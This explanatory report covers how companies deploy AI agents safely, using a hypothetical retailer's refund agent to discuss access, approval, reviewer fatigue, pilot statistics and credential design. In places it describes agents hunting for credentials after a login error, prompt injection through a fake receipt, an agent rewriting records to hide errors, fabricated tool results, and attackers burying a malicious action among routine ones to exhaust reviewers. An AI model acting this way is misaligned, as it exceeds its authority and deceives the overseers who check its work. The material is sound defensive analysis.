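# Autonomy and safety when companies deploy AI agents

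## What a company hands over to an AI agent, and what it risks

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. A chatbot leaves the person to act on its answers, but an agent can take those actions itself. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. The main appeal in each case is that the agent finishes work without an employee constantly supervising it.

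The same tools let an agent do damage. It can delete data, as Replit's coding agent did to a customer's live database in 2025, leak data, or do far more than anyone asked. Companies can limit what an agent can reach, require a person's consent before it acts, or keep full records of what it does, but each of these reduces the speed or scope that made the agent worth having. It is less clear whether this tradeoff keeps companies from trying agents at all or only determines which trials they run.

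### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical online kitchenware retailer uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds, edit customer records and send replies. A customer writes that her £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, she wants a refund, and she has moved house since ordering.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop: plan a step, act, observe the outcome, repeat. Here the language model starts by requesting the order record. It cannot open the database itself, so it produces a request that names a tool and the inputs for it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The record shows one £40 kettle, delivered six days ago. The shop's policy allows refunds for damage within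 thirty days, so the model requests a £40 refund. The payment system returns an error because the customer's card has expired, so the agent changes its plan and writes to ask how she would like the money. She sends new card details, the refund goes through, and the agent updates her address and confirms.

*Access* means the systems, data and operations an agent's credentials allow it to use, and it matters every time the harness carries out a request. The lookup tool might open only this customer's orders or every order the shop has taken, and the model's request for the kettle order would look the same either way. *Least privilege* is the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs. It is easier to grant *standing permission*, which is access that the company gives in advance and leaves in place, with no check when the agent acts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*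 (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied cyber agencies, describes how this could go wrong for an agent much like the retailer's. A company gives a support-ticket agent broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on, uses the old permissions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Approval happens after the agent requests an action and before the harness executes it. *Human approval* is a person's consent to the proposed action. For example, the harness holds the £40 refund until someone on the service team clicks yes. *Automated review* uses a second model or a set of rules instead, such as a rule that allows refunds under £50 and blocks the rest.

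The system logs each call the agent makes. An *audit trail* is a record from which others can establish what an agent did, when, and on whose authority. A log line reading "refund, £40, 14:02" shows what the agent did and when. The record must also link the refund to the customer's message, the policy and any approver to show on whose authority the agent acted.

The expired card is the awkward moment in the story, since no instruction covered it. An agent that stops at every such question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and one that always pushes on will sometimes misread what people wanted, a balance that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* treats as one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

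### Autonomy and access

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does between points of human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same model with the same tools can run at any of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer watches the agent work and can step in.

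An agent's access varies separately from its autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls this access "agency" and gives it five levels of its own, ranging from working on text that somebody supplies to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

One version works overnight. It reads last quarter's refund tickets for signs that a particular warehouse packs badly, and leaves a summary on an internal page. It runs unattended for six hours on read-only credentials. Safin and Balta call this kind of design an autonomous monitor and rate it as viable even under strict compliance rules, because the agent cannot alter any record. Read-only access does protect records from changes, but it doesn't keep their contents confidential. If the summary names customers and is on a page that contractors can open, the agent has leaked customer data.

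In the other version, an employee approves every step, but the IT department was in a hurry and gave the agent an administrator's credentials. The agent has almost no autonomy, yet one careless click can wipe the customer database, and an outsider who steals the credentials doesn't have to go through the approval screen. Safin and Balta also consider high access viable where a person triggers each step, but their conclusion depends heavily on that person checking properly each time.

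An agent's access largely determines its *blast radius*, the damage a wrong action can do. Its autonomy mostly affects the chance that a wrong action gets through. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, sorts risk factors in nearly the same way. It lists the scope and reversibility of actions under impact, and autonomy under likelihood. It lists access to external systems under both, because an agent with such access can leak data to outsiders and also takes in text that outsiders wrote.

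Safin and Balta insist that approving an action does not make it reversible. Once the £40 refund has reached the customer's card, the company can't undo it, even if a member of staff approved it. Keeping refunds pending until the evening would let staff cancel a bad one, but customers would have to wait until then for their money.

### Four ways a refund goes wrong

An *unintended action* is one that the responsible person did not ask for and would not have approved. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe an automated reviewer for their coding agent and distinguish four causes of dangerous actions. They had software work in mind, but all four causes also apply to the shop.

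The agent may be overeager, pursuing the right goal but going further than the user would allow. If the kettle refund fails, for example, the agent might find a finance-team password in an old ticket and use it to pay the customer by bank transfer. She would get her money, as everyone wanted, but nobody had given the agent access to the finance system. Anthropic's incident log contains a similar case, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The engineers find such cases tricky to catch because the agent's reasoning looks like problem-solving and contains nothing hostile.

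An AI agent makes honest mistakes when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, if two customers called J. Patel live in the same building, the agent might mistake their records for duplicates and merge them, and one customer would start receiving the other's parcels.

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, a fraudster could send a retailer's support agent a fake receipt with small print saying that a manager has approved refunds on every order since January. The fraudster needs no password, only access to the contact form, which the retailer can't realistically close.

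The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. At the retailer, this could be an agent that rewrites old refund entries to make its error count look better before a review. Anthropic's alignment researchers list altered records among the concrete behaviours developers can measure and guard against. The engineers wrote that they did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, but in September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude models had acted in a misaligned way in several incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models never strayed from the exercises testers had given them and did not try to hide what they did, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These incidents look more like overeagerness with far higher stakes than like a model pursuing a goal of its own.

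Engineers respond to all four causes by blocking the action, but some actions are harder for a check to recognise than others. A £50 cap stops a fraudulent £900 refund whatever the cause, while the merge of the Patel records looks to a check like any other edit.

### What each safeguard costs

Safeguards differ in how much they slow or stop actions that the company wants. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to their own logs. No customer ever needs the refund agent to edit a log, so this rule takes the retailer some work to set up but doesn't interfere afterwards. A ban on editing customer records prevents the Patel merger, but it also means somebody else has to enter the kettle customer's new address.

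| Safeguard | On the refund agent | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Orders and refunds, but no record edits | Scope, plus setup work to define what each task needs |
| Human approval | Staff confirm each refund | Time, and reviewers' attention |
| Automated review | A second model checks each refund against the request | Setup work and computing; some good refunds blocked, some bad ones missed |
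| Audit trail | Every call logged with its requester and approver | Setup work, storage, and hours spent reading; little delay |

Least privilege is meant to leave an agent all the access its current task needs, but nobody knows those needs in advance. A complaint about a lid, for example, turned out to involve an expired card and a house move. Anthropic's engineers describe the same difficulty with sandboxes for their coding agent, where each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Across a whole company, walled-off environments reduce leaks but also leave employees coordinating disconnected agents by hand, according to *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) by the consultancy PwC. PwC advises companies on such matters and gives no figure for the loss.

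The time that approvals take is easier to estimate. If the retailer handles 600 refunds a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking takes twenty hours of staff time a day, nearly three full-time jobs. At ten seconds each, the total falls to an hour and forty minutes, but ten seconds is barely enough to open the order. Reviewers with that many requests tend to approve them, and users of Anthropic's coding agent accept nearly all the prompts they see. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, so it recommends approval at selected points, such as payments, permanent deletions and other irreversible steps.

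The Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators, not the agent, to choose those points. Safin and Balta also see a use for pauses that the agent itself starts when its confidence is low. The retailer could combine the two by setting a fixed rule that every refund over £100 goes to a person and also letting the agent stop and ask about an expired card.

The Directorate's wider advice is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. A retailer that followed this strictly would not give the agent any access to customer records.

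### Four decisions, not one

A firm that asks whether to "use agents" has at least four options, and they carry very different risks.

A company can deploy an agent without a trial, or first run a trial in which the agent cannot change anything real. It can use a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which the agent's actions cannot affect live systems. For the retailer, that would be a copy of the shop with made-up customers. It can also use *shadow mode*, in which the agent proposes actions and people carry them out or discard them. Shadow mode tests the agent on real tickets, including confused requests and fraud, but it also exposes real personal data to the agent and saves little labour, because staff still issue every refund. A sandbox avoids the privacy problem but is less realistic. IMDA advises firms to test in conditions as close to production as possible, and to weigh that against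 the danger of giving an agent working tools too early.

The retailer can also run a trial with live access, in which the agent makes real payments, perhaps of up to £30 and on one ticket in twenty. IMDA suggests limiting such rollouts by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can access. The retailer can instead deploy the agent across the whole inbox.

A *pilot* is a limited trial of an agent before wider deployment. The word covers both shadow mode and live payouts, so claims that firms are "holding back" are hard to interpret. A retailer that refuses to let an agent move money may never have tried one, or may have had one drafting refunds in shadow mode for a year.

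In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. Companies ran internal agents whose output a person or a software test could check, and tightly limited customer-facing agents that followed a handbook and declined to answer when they had no source. The limits gave companies more control but made the agents less flexible. An agent that both faces customers and pays out money is fairly bold by comparison. These patterns are consistent with the idea that safety concerns shape what companies try. They are weaker evidence on whether those concerns stop companies from trying, because the consultations centred on agents already in use or under exploration and would miss companies that never started.

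## The theory of when delegation pays and what a trial can prove

Economists modelled delegation long before AI agents existed. Their work and some elementary probability help answer two questions: which of an agent's actions are worth a person's time, and how much a trial without failures proves. The answers rest on the models' assumptions rather than on observations, and the retailer example uses invented figures.

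### Bosses, subordinates and software

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate both look for a good project, and looking takes effort. The boss gains B from her own favourite project but only αB on average from the subordinate's favourite (α is at most 1), because he also cares about perks, his career or an easy life.

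If the boss keeps the decision, she picks her favourite when she finds it, which happens with probability E. When she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate has found, and the subordinate finds something with probability e. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB. If she delegates, the subordinate's choice takes priority and hers is used only when the subordinate finds nothing, so her expected payoff is e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B.

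Delegation also changes how hard the boss and the subordinate search. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to search, so e rises, while the boss has less reason, so E falls. Suppose B is 100, and delegating moves e from 0.4 to 0.8 and E from 0.5 to 0.3. If the subordinate's favourite is worth 60 to the boss, she gets 62 on average by keeping the decision and 54 by delegating. If it is worth 90, she gets 68 by keeping the decision and 78 by delegating. Delegation gives her more initiative from the subordinate but less control, so whether she benefits depends largely on how closely their interests match.

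Some of this fits AI agents well. A reviewer who approves a refund without opening the order has formal authority over it, but the agent has the real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems that choose which options managers see. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at some cost, so she steps in only when the stakes justify it. That arrangement suits a change of address, which the company can easily undo, but not a refund that has already reached the customer's card.

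The assumption that the subordinate has private interests fits AI agents less well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that developers can still give a system an incomplete objective, or one with loopholes that it exploits. The boss then still gets less than B, even though the agent isn't seeking private benefits.

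The 1997 model's assumption about effort fails for AI agents. An agent does not search less thoroughly because a manager might overrule it, so the main benefit of delegation in that model disappears. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the model with an AI that has no significant effort cost. In their version, the human worker has less reason to search as the AI improves. In the simplest case, where the worker's interests match the company's, an AI that finds the right answer half the time also halves the worker's effort. Together they find it 75% of the time, whereas the worker alone would always have found it. That extreme result depends on the assumed cost of effort, but the loss of worker effort matters for any company that plans to rely on its staff to catch what the AI misses.

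Aghion and Tirole also assume that an uninformed subordinate would rather admit it than propose something at random, since some projects are disastrous for everyone. AI agents often don't behave this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 25 of them, the failure began with a fabrication, such as a lookup that the agent reported but never performed. This makes approving proposals without checking them more dangerous than in the 1997 model, where an uninformed boss still gains on average by approving a proposal.

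### When a review is worth its cost

Software doesn't need to be motivated, so the gain from letting it act alone is mostly saved labour and time. For each type of action, a company can weigh that saving against the harm mistakes could cause.

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, c the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − c) × L, plus r for the review. The review therefore pays when

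p × c × L > r.

Suppose the kitchenware retailer has an American branch where the agent errs on 0.5% of actions, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each review costs $2. A review is then worth its cost only if a mistake would cost more than $800. Checking a $40 refund saves ten cents on average, so the agent should issue small refunds without review. If a wrong change to a supplier's bank details would divert a $20,000 payment, checking the change saves $50 on average, so a person should review every such change.

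The hard part is estimating L. If the agent has misread the refund policy, it will probably make the same mistake on every similar ticket, and 5,000 wrongful refunds of $40 cost $200,000, though each is far below the threshold. Spot checks help because catching one mistake can stop the rest. If staff can undo an action, L falls to roughly the cost of undoing it. The rule can also change the error rate, because once fraudsters learn that nobody checks refunds under $800, they will ask for $790. r should include the customer's wait and the good actions that reviewers wrongly refuse.

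*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models a company that chooses how much authority to give an agent, on a scale from 0 to 4. More authority lets the agent do more tasks, but the risk of an incident grows with the square of the authority level, so moving from level 2 to level 4 quadruples the risk. The squared relationship is an assumption, but it helps explain why a company might reduce an agent's authority before hiring more reviewers.

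*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar version of the review rule, in which reviewers catch every error. If errors don't affect later actions, the company should review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, some review is worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single action is less than the cost of checking it. In one example, the expected harm is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to check about a fifth of actions.

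The catch rate c is easy to overlook because nobody sees the errors that reviewers miss. Researchers have run experiments on human reviewers, but a company needs the figure for its own staff and screens. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers stop. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

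### Why more review can catch less

The review rule treats c as fixed, but a person who has approved three hundred requests is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches everything up to some capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

Suppose that the branch's agent proposes 200 actions in a day and ten of them are harmful. A screening model ranks them by risk, and the riskiest 50 include eight of the harmful ones. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 checks those and catches all eight. Now suppose a manager sends the reviewer all 200 in random order. The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 50, about 59% of those in the next 40, and 20% of those in the last 110. The average is 48%, so the reviewer catches about five of the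 ten harmful actions, three fewer than before, despite doing four times as many reviews.

Turan ran the same kind of calculation on 125 actions by coding agents. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. For capacities of 10 and 25, the best policy sent 64%. These percentages aren't targets for a real company, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled two thirds of them as needing approval or a block, whereas most of a retailer's queue is harmless. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve for the simulation rather than measuring it on people, and any reviewer who tires steeply enough will produce a similar result.

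An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after only 50 filler actions. A policy that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 filler actions. With 250, both policies were equally vulnerable.

If fatigue lowers c from 50% to 20%, the $800 threshold rises to $2,000. Each extra review also makes the later ones slightly worse, a cost that r doesn't include. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a fixed budget that a company should spend where it improves results most, which is a reason to check the bank details and not the kettles. Reid and colleagues would cap the load per reviewer. Once the queue exceeds the cap, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones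 or add reviewers.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company should always somewhat overload managers who supervise people, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their manager is too busy to interfere. An AI agent does not need that incentive, so overloading its reviewer only lets more errors through.

### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it must be about 99.8% reliable per step. A small error rate per action, like the 0.5% in the review example, can therefore lead to a large error rate per task.

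Human involvement adds up across steps in the same way. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a multinational's purchasing records, covering about 252,000 cases and 1.6 million events. They tested rules that hand a step to a person when similar situations are rare, staff have responded in many different ways, or a lot of money is involved. One strict rule left the agent 53% of steps but only 7% of cases from start to finish. A manager who hears that the agent handles half the steps may not realise that a person still has to work on almost every order.

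Steps are rarely independent, though. Positive correlation between errors raises the chance of a flawless run above what the formula predicts, although *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) calls the formula an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with 98% reliability per step. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes 68% of its 50-step tasks, not 61%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Pal and Bhattacharya found the same pattern when they simulated an agent on purchasing cases that they had held back. Under one rule, the formula predicted that 40% of cases would finish without a wrong step by the agent, and 50% did.

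However, Alenezi is right to worry about the damage, because once a run has gone wrong, a cascade can turn one bad record into forty. The formula also overestimates success if a company measures q on short tasks and then gives the agent longer, harder ones.

Another reason to doubt the formula is that agents can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, so a wrong step doesn't always mean a failed task. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures can't show how often agents recover, but they do show what happens when agents don't. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and in 74 of the 95 runs the agents reused the bad information. In 68 runs something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. This suggests that having someone read the evidence the agent ignored early in a task is more useful than having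 them check the final answer.

It is also unclear whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that AI agents have something like a half-life, so an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour completes a quarter of those that take two hours. On that model, the same agent reaches 90% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of under a minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's newer conclusion that the failure rate declines as a task continues, but argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same decline even if the agent never becomes more reliable within any of them. A company therefore shouldn't assume an agent is safer to leave alone because it has run smoothly for three hours.

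### What a clean trial proves

A pilot buys information, and the information is worth paying for only if it could change what the company does next.

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 70% chance that its agent is good and full deployment would earn $100,000, and a 30% chance that it is bad and deployment would lose $300,000. On average, deployment loses $20,000, so without more information the retailer should decline. A perfect pilot would let it deploy only a good agent, and would be worth $70,000. If the pilot always passes a good agent but catches a bad one only half the time, it is worth $25,000. If it catches a bad agent only a fifth of the time, it is worth nothing, because deployment would lose money on average even after a pass and the retailer should decline whatever the result.

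A trial with no disasters can only put an upper limit on how often they happen. If each action independently has probability x of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in n actions is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for x gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 actions without a disaster, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such actions.

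| Actions without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time at 600 actions a day | Time at 30 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Half a day | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 days | 100 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 days | 1,000 days |

The last column is for a pilot that covers one ticket in twenty, which would take nearly three years to reach the bottom row. Even that might not reassure anybody, because at 600 actions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a disaster about every seventeen days. A single disaster during the trial also weakens the result considerably, because one disaster in 300 actions raises the upper bound on the disaster rate to about 1.6%.

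*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by counting errors would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic one. Safety engineers also model how systems can fail and limit how bad a failure can get. A company that deploys agents can do the same. It may never be able to prove that disasters are very rare, but it can immediately cap the size of the payments an agent can make.

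The rule also assumes that staff would notice every disaster, but a wrongly merged customer record could go unnoticed for months. If staff notice only half of disasters, 300 apparently clean actions put an upper limit of 2% on the true rate, instead of 1%.

The trial must also resemble the deployment that follows. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A trial on neatly written tickets is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will handle angry, rambling ones. Fraudsters may not bother to attack a small pilot, and if the supplier replaces the underlying model, part of the old evidence no longer applies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that companies want agents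 because they can handle situations nobody has spelled out, so no test can cover everything they might do.

### What past records cannot show

A company might hope to skip some of this by using its existing records. The retailer has years of tickets showing what staff did and what resulted, so perhaps it could estimate how the agent's choices would have turned out.

This works only if the people in the records sometimes took each action the agent might take, in the same kind of situation. Statisticians call this a support condition. If staff have never refunded a $900 order without getting the goods back, the records contain no outcomes for that choice, and ten more years of the same records wouldn't add any.

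Pal and Bhattacharya measure a milder version of the problem, in which examples exist but are scarce. They call the share of decisions with too few precedents "blind mass". When they sorted the huge purchasing log only by its 42 types of activity, almost every type had plenty of examples. They then added details that matter for control, such as the type of item, its value and whether a person or a system was acting. This produced 668 situations and 3,262 combinations of a situation and a next step. About one decision in eight now belonged to a combination with fewer than 1,000 examples. Even 1,000 precedents without a disaster only put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the disaster rate.

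Pal and Bhattacharya's simulated agent also shows the limits of historical records. It chose whatever step staff had most often taken in that situation, and they counted a choice as correct if it matched what staff did next, so an agent that found a better way to handle an order would have scored worse. The simulation still gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between autonomy and errors. As they relaxed the rule for involving people, human steps fell from 3.0 to 1.9 per case, and the share of cases without a wrong step by the agent fell from 56% to 45%.

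A restricted pilot leaves the same kind of gap in its records, because the restrictions make it safe by removing the cases that would reveal most about unrestricted use. Suppose the retailer caps the agent's refunds at $30 and runs it on 300 tickets. The retailer knows in advance that the refunds can't cost more than $9,000, however badly the agent behaves. But the trial contains no $500 refunds, so it can't show how the agent would handle one. If staff approve each refund, the trial shows how the agent and its reviewers perform together, and the company never sees what the rejected refunds would have led to. If the agent has no access to the customer database, a clean record is no evidence that it wouldn't delete the database if it could.

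A company can partly get around this by widening access in stages, for example by raising the cap to $60 and then $120. Each stage adds new cases at a loss the company can still calculate. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models a similar approach, in which an organisation updates its beliefs about an AI system as evidence arrives and adjusts how much weight it gives the system's recommendations. In simulations, this did better than fixed rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly pulled back towards the organisation's existing method did best. The model blends the AI's recommendation with that existing method, which makes sense for an investment portfolio. A refund can't be blended in this way because it is either issued or not, so the retailer would have to adjust the cap or the share of tickets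 instead.

In theory, then, safety concerns need not stop a company from running a trial, because it can usually make the trial small enough to bear the possible losses. They are more likely to stop the company from removing the agent's cap after a capped trial goes well.

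## Limiting what agents can reach: designs and tests

A £30 cap on refunds protects the retailer only if the agent cannot exceed it. Writing "never refund more than £30" in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that, because the model can misread the rule and a fraudster's message can override it. Software outside the model has to reject any refund above £30. Companies already own plenty of software that rejects requests, but they bought most of it to control employees and ordinary programs, which behave differently from agents.

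### Why existing access systems fit badly

An employee gets an account on joining the company, new permissions on changing jobs and a closed account on leaving. An engineer sets up an ordinary program's account once, and the program may then run for years. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that agents don't fit either pattern. (They work at Aurite AI, which builds access controls for agents.)

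An agent may exist for a single task. If a person has to register each agent before it starts, staff will skip registration or, once the queue gets long enough, run their agents outside the system.

Agents also choose their actions, and the details of each, as they run, so nobody has a full list of their possible requests in advance. With an ordinary program, an engineer can read the code, make that list and permit only those requests. Network rules are of limited help because they control which systems an agent can contact, not what it requests from them. A rule that lets the refund agent reach the payment system treats a £40 refund and a £4,000 one the same.

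Anyone with a key to a model provider's service can create an agent, so a company has no reliable list of the agents it runs. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for mismatches between sources, such as a running program that holds a valid credential but does not appear in anyone's code. They have written software that scans for agents but have not yet put it into use.

Oswal and Cadeddu base their argument on design experience from a few private pilots and report no measured results. Their argument also doesn't fit every agent. A retailer's single refund agent, for example, might run all year with the same four tools, much like an ordinary program. They concede that simple checks inside the agent's own software are enough when the possible actions are few and fixed, the agent deals with nobody outside the company, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. A small internal pilot may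 well meet those conditions, but an agent that pays customers doesn't.

### One refund, three kinds of credential

A credential is something a program presents to show that it should have access to a system, such as a password or secret key. Suppose the complaint about the cracked kettle arrives at 2 p.m. Maya, who supervises the service team, can refund up to £500, edit customer records and read supplier invoices.

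The quickest way to set up the agent is to have it log in as Maya. It looks up the order, refunds £40 and emails the customer, and every system treats each step as hers. This takes minutes and costs nothing extra to run. But the agent can also read supplier invoices and edit any customer's record, neither of which the refund requires. If it refunds the wrong customer, the payment log shows Maya's name, and nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent issued the refund. Stopping the agent quickly means locking Maya out too. If she moves to the finance team and is given more access, the agent gets that access as well.

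A company can delegate more carefully by issuing a credential that names both Maya and the agent and gives the agent only some of her permissions. This works well when many employees share one agent, because an agent working for a trainee then can't do anything the trainee couldn't. However, a supervisor's permissions still far exceed what an agent needs for the kettle task.

The retailer could instead give the agent its own standing account, with permission to read orders and issue refunds. The logs would then separate the agent's actions from Maya's, and the company could switch the agent off without affecting anybody else. However, the account would need enough access for every ticket the agent might see, and it would keep that access even when no ticket was open. Anyone who stole the key could read every order and issue refunds until somebody noticed and replaced the key.

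A standing account also creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to have them deleted. In another of the Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker gains a purchasing agent's broad access through a minor tool and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. Neither scenario requires the model to malfunction. The cost of running a standing account includes regular permission reviews, which are easy to put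 off.

The third arrangement is a short-lived credential for one task. When the ticket opens, a credential service inspects the running program, including where it runs and under which account, instead of relying on identity details the program supplies. The service then issues a credential that covers only this order and expires in, say, ten minutes. When the agent requests the refund, a separate service releases the payment only after checking that the order belongs to this customer, that the amount is no more than she paid, and that nobody has switched the agent off since the ticket opened. A thief who steals the credential can use it only to refund this order.

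Oswal and Cadeddu's system works roughly this way, but its credential proves only which agent is asking. The system applies the limits by checking each action.

The expired card and the house move would each require more access than the original ticket suggested. If the agent can widen its own credential, a planted instruction can make it do so, but if a person has to widen it, the customer waits. The limits also don't prevent mistakes within them, so a customer who lies about a cracked lid still gets £40. The identity check only shows which program is asking, so the agent still passes if an attacker has tampered with one of its components or with a tool description that the model reads.

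Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the considerable burden of running such a system. Every action has to wait for a trip across the network, a policy check and a written record of the decision, though they give no figure for the delay. Every agent also needs a helper program to fetch and renew its credentials, and they call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have encountered. The first agent takes several times as much code as it would without the system, but later agents reuse most of that code. If the checking service fails, the system has to block every action, so a fault would stop every refund the agent handles.

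### Sandboxes, read-only access and typed actions

Sandboxes are useful for live work as well as trials. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, recommend running the agent without administrator rights, showing it only its own files and letting it connect only to the platform it works on. They also recommend that a small program outside the sandbox hold the credential and attach it to each outgoing request, so that the agent never sees the credential and cannot leak it. They did not do this in their own experiments, where the agent could read its credentials. None of these measures prevents a refund to the wrong person, because a refund agent has to reach the payment system.

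Read-only access is the simplest limit for an agent that only looks things up. Bechard and colleagues at the business software company ServiceNow checked what agents with broad access did on tasks that asked only for information. In 9 of 465 runs, the agent tried to change something anyway. In the clearest case, the task was to read the access code for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the code with a new one. At the retailer's 600 tickets a day, a 2% rate would mean about a dozen such attempts daily. Read-only credentials would block all of them without interfering with the task.

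An agent that issues refunds has to change things, so it needs a different limit, such as *typed actions*. These are a fixed menu of operations, each with a form that ordinary software checks before the operation runs. For a refund, the form might require an order number, an amount and a reason from a list. The software rejects the request if the amount is more than the customer paid or if the order belongs to someone else, and the agent can't send the payment system anything that isn't on the menu. Sohail and Haider (2026) built a version for *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* in which each action also includes a rule about who may use it. The action then runs through the same software that employees use, so the company's existing business rules still apply.

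These forms can easily include limits on amounts, but a cap on each refund isn't enough, because small refunds add up. The retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds and a rule of one refund per order. If an agent's connection drops, it may not receive confirmation that a refund went through and may send a second. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gateway that blocks such repeats. It also checks each request's format, permissions, scope and risk, and holds riskier requests until a person confirms them.

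Pan and Hou vary the amount of checking with the task. Simple lookups go straight to the gateway, a second model reviews plans that would change records, and bulk changes get a further check afterwards. On their own platform, 55% of tasks took the lightest route. They report that varying the checks cut delays by 47% and computing costs by 58% compared with full checks on every task, without increasing errors on risky actions. The figures come from the system's designers, but the idea makes sense, since most of a refund agent's requests are lookups.

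Someone has to write the menu of allowed actions and keep it up to date. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that isn't on the menu and logs the attempt, so that staff can decide whether to add the action. It keeps one entry for each type of action rather than each attempt, because a refused agent tends to keep retrying and could fill the log by itself. In a pilot, the log is a useful list of what the agent turned out to need. However, the affected customers' requests are held up until someone acts on it.

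### A test with and without constraints

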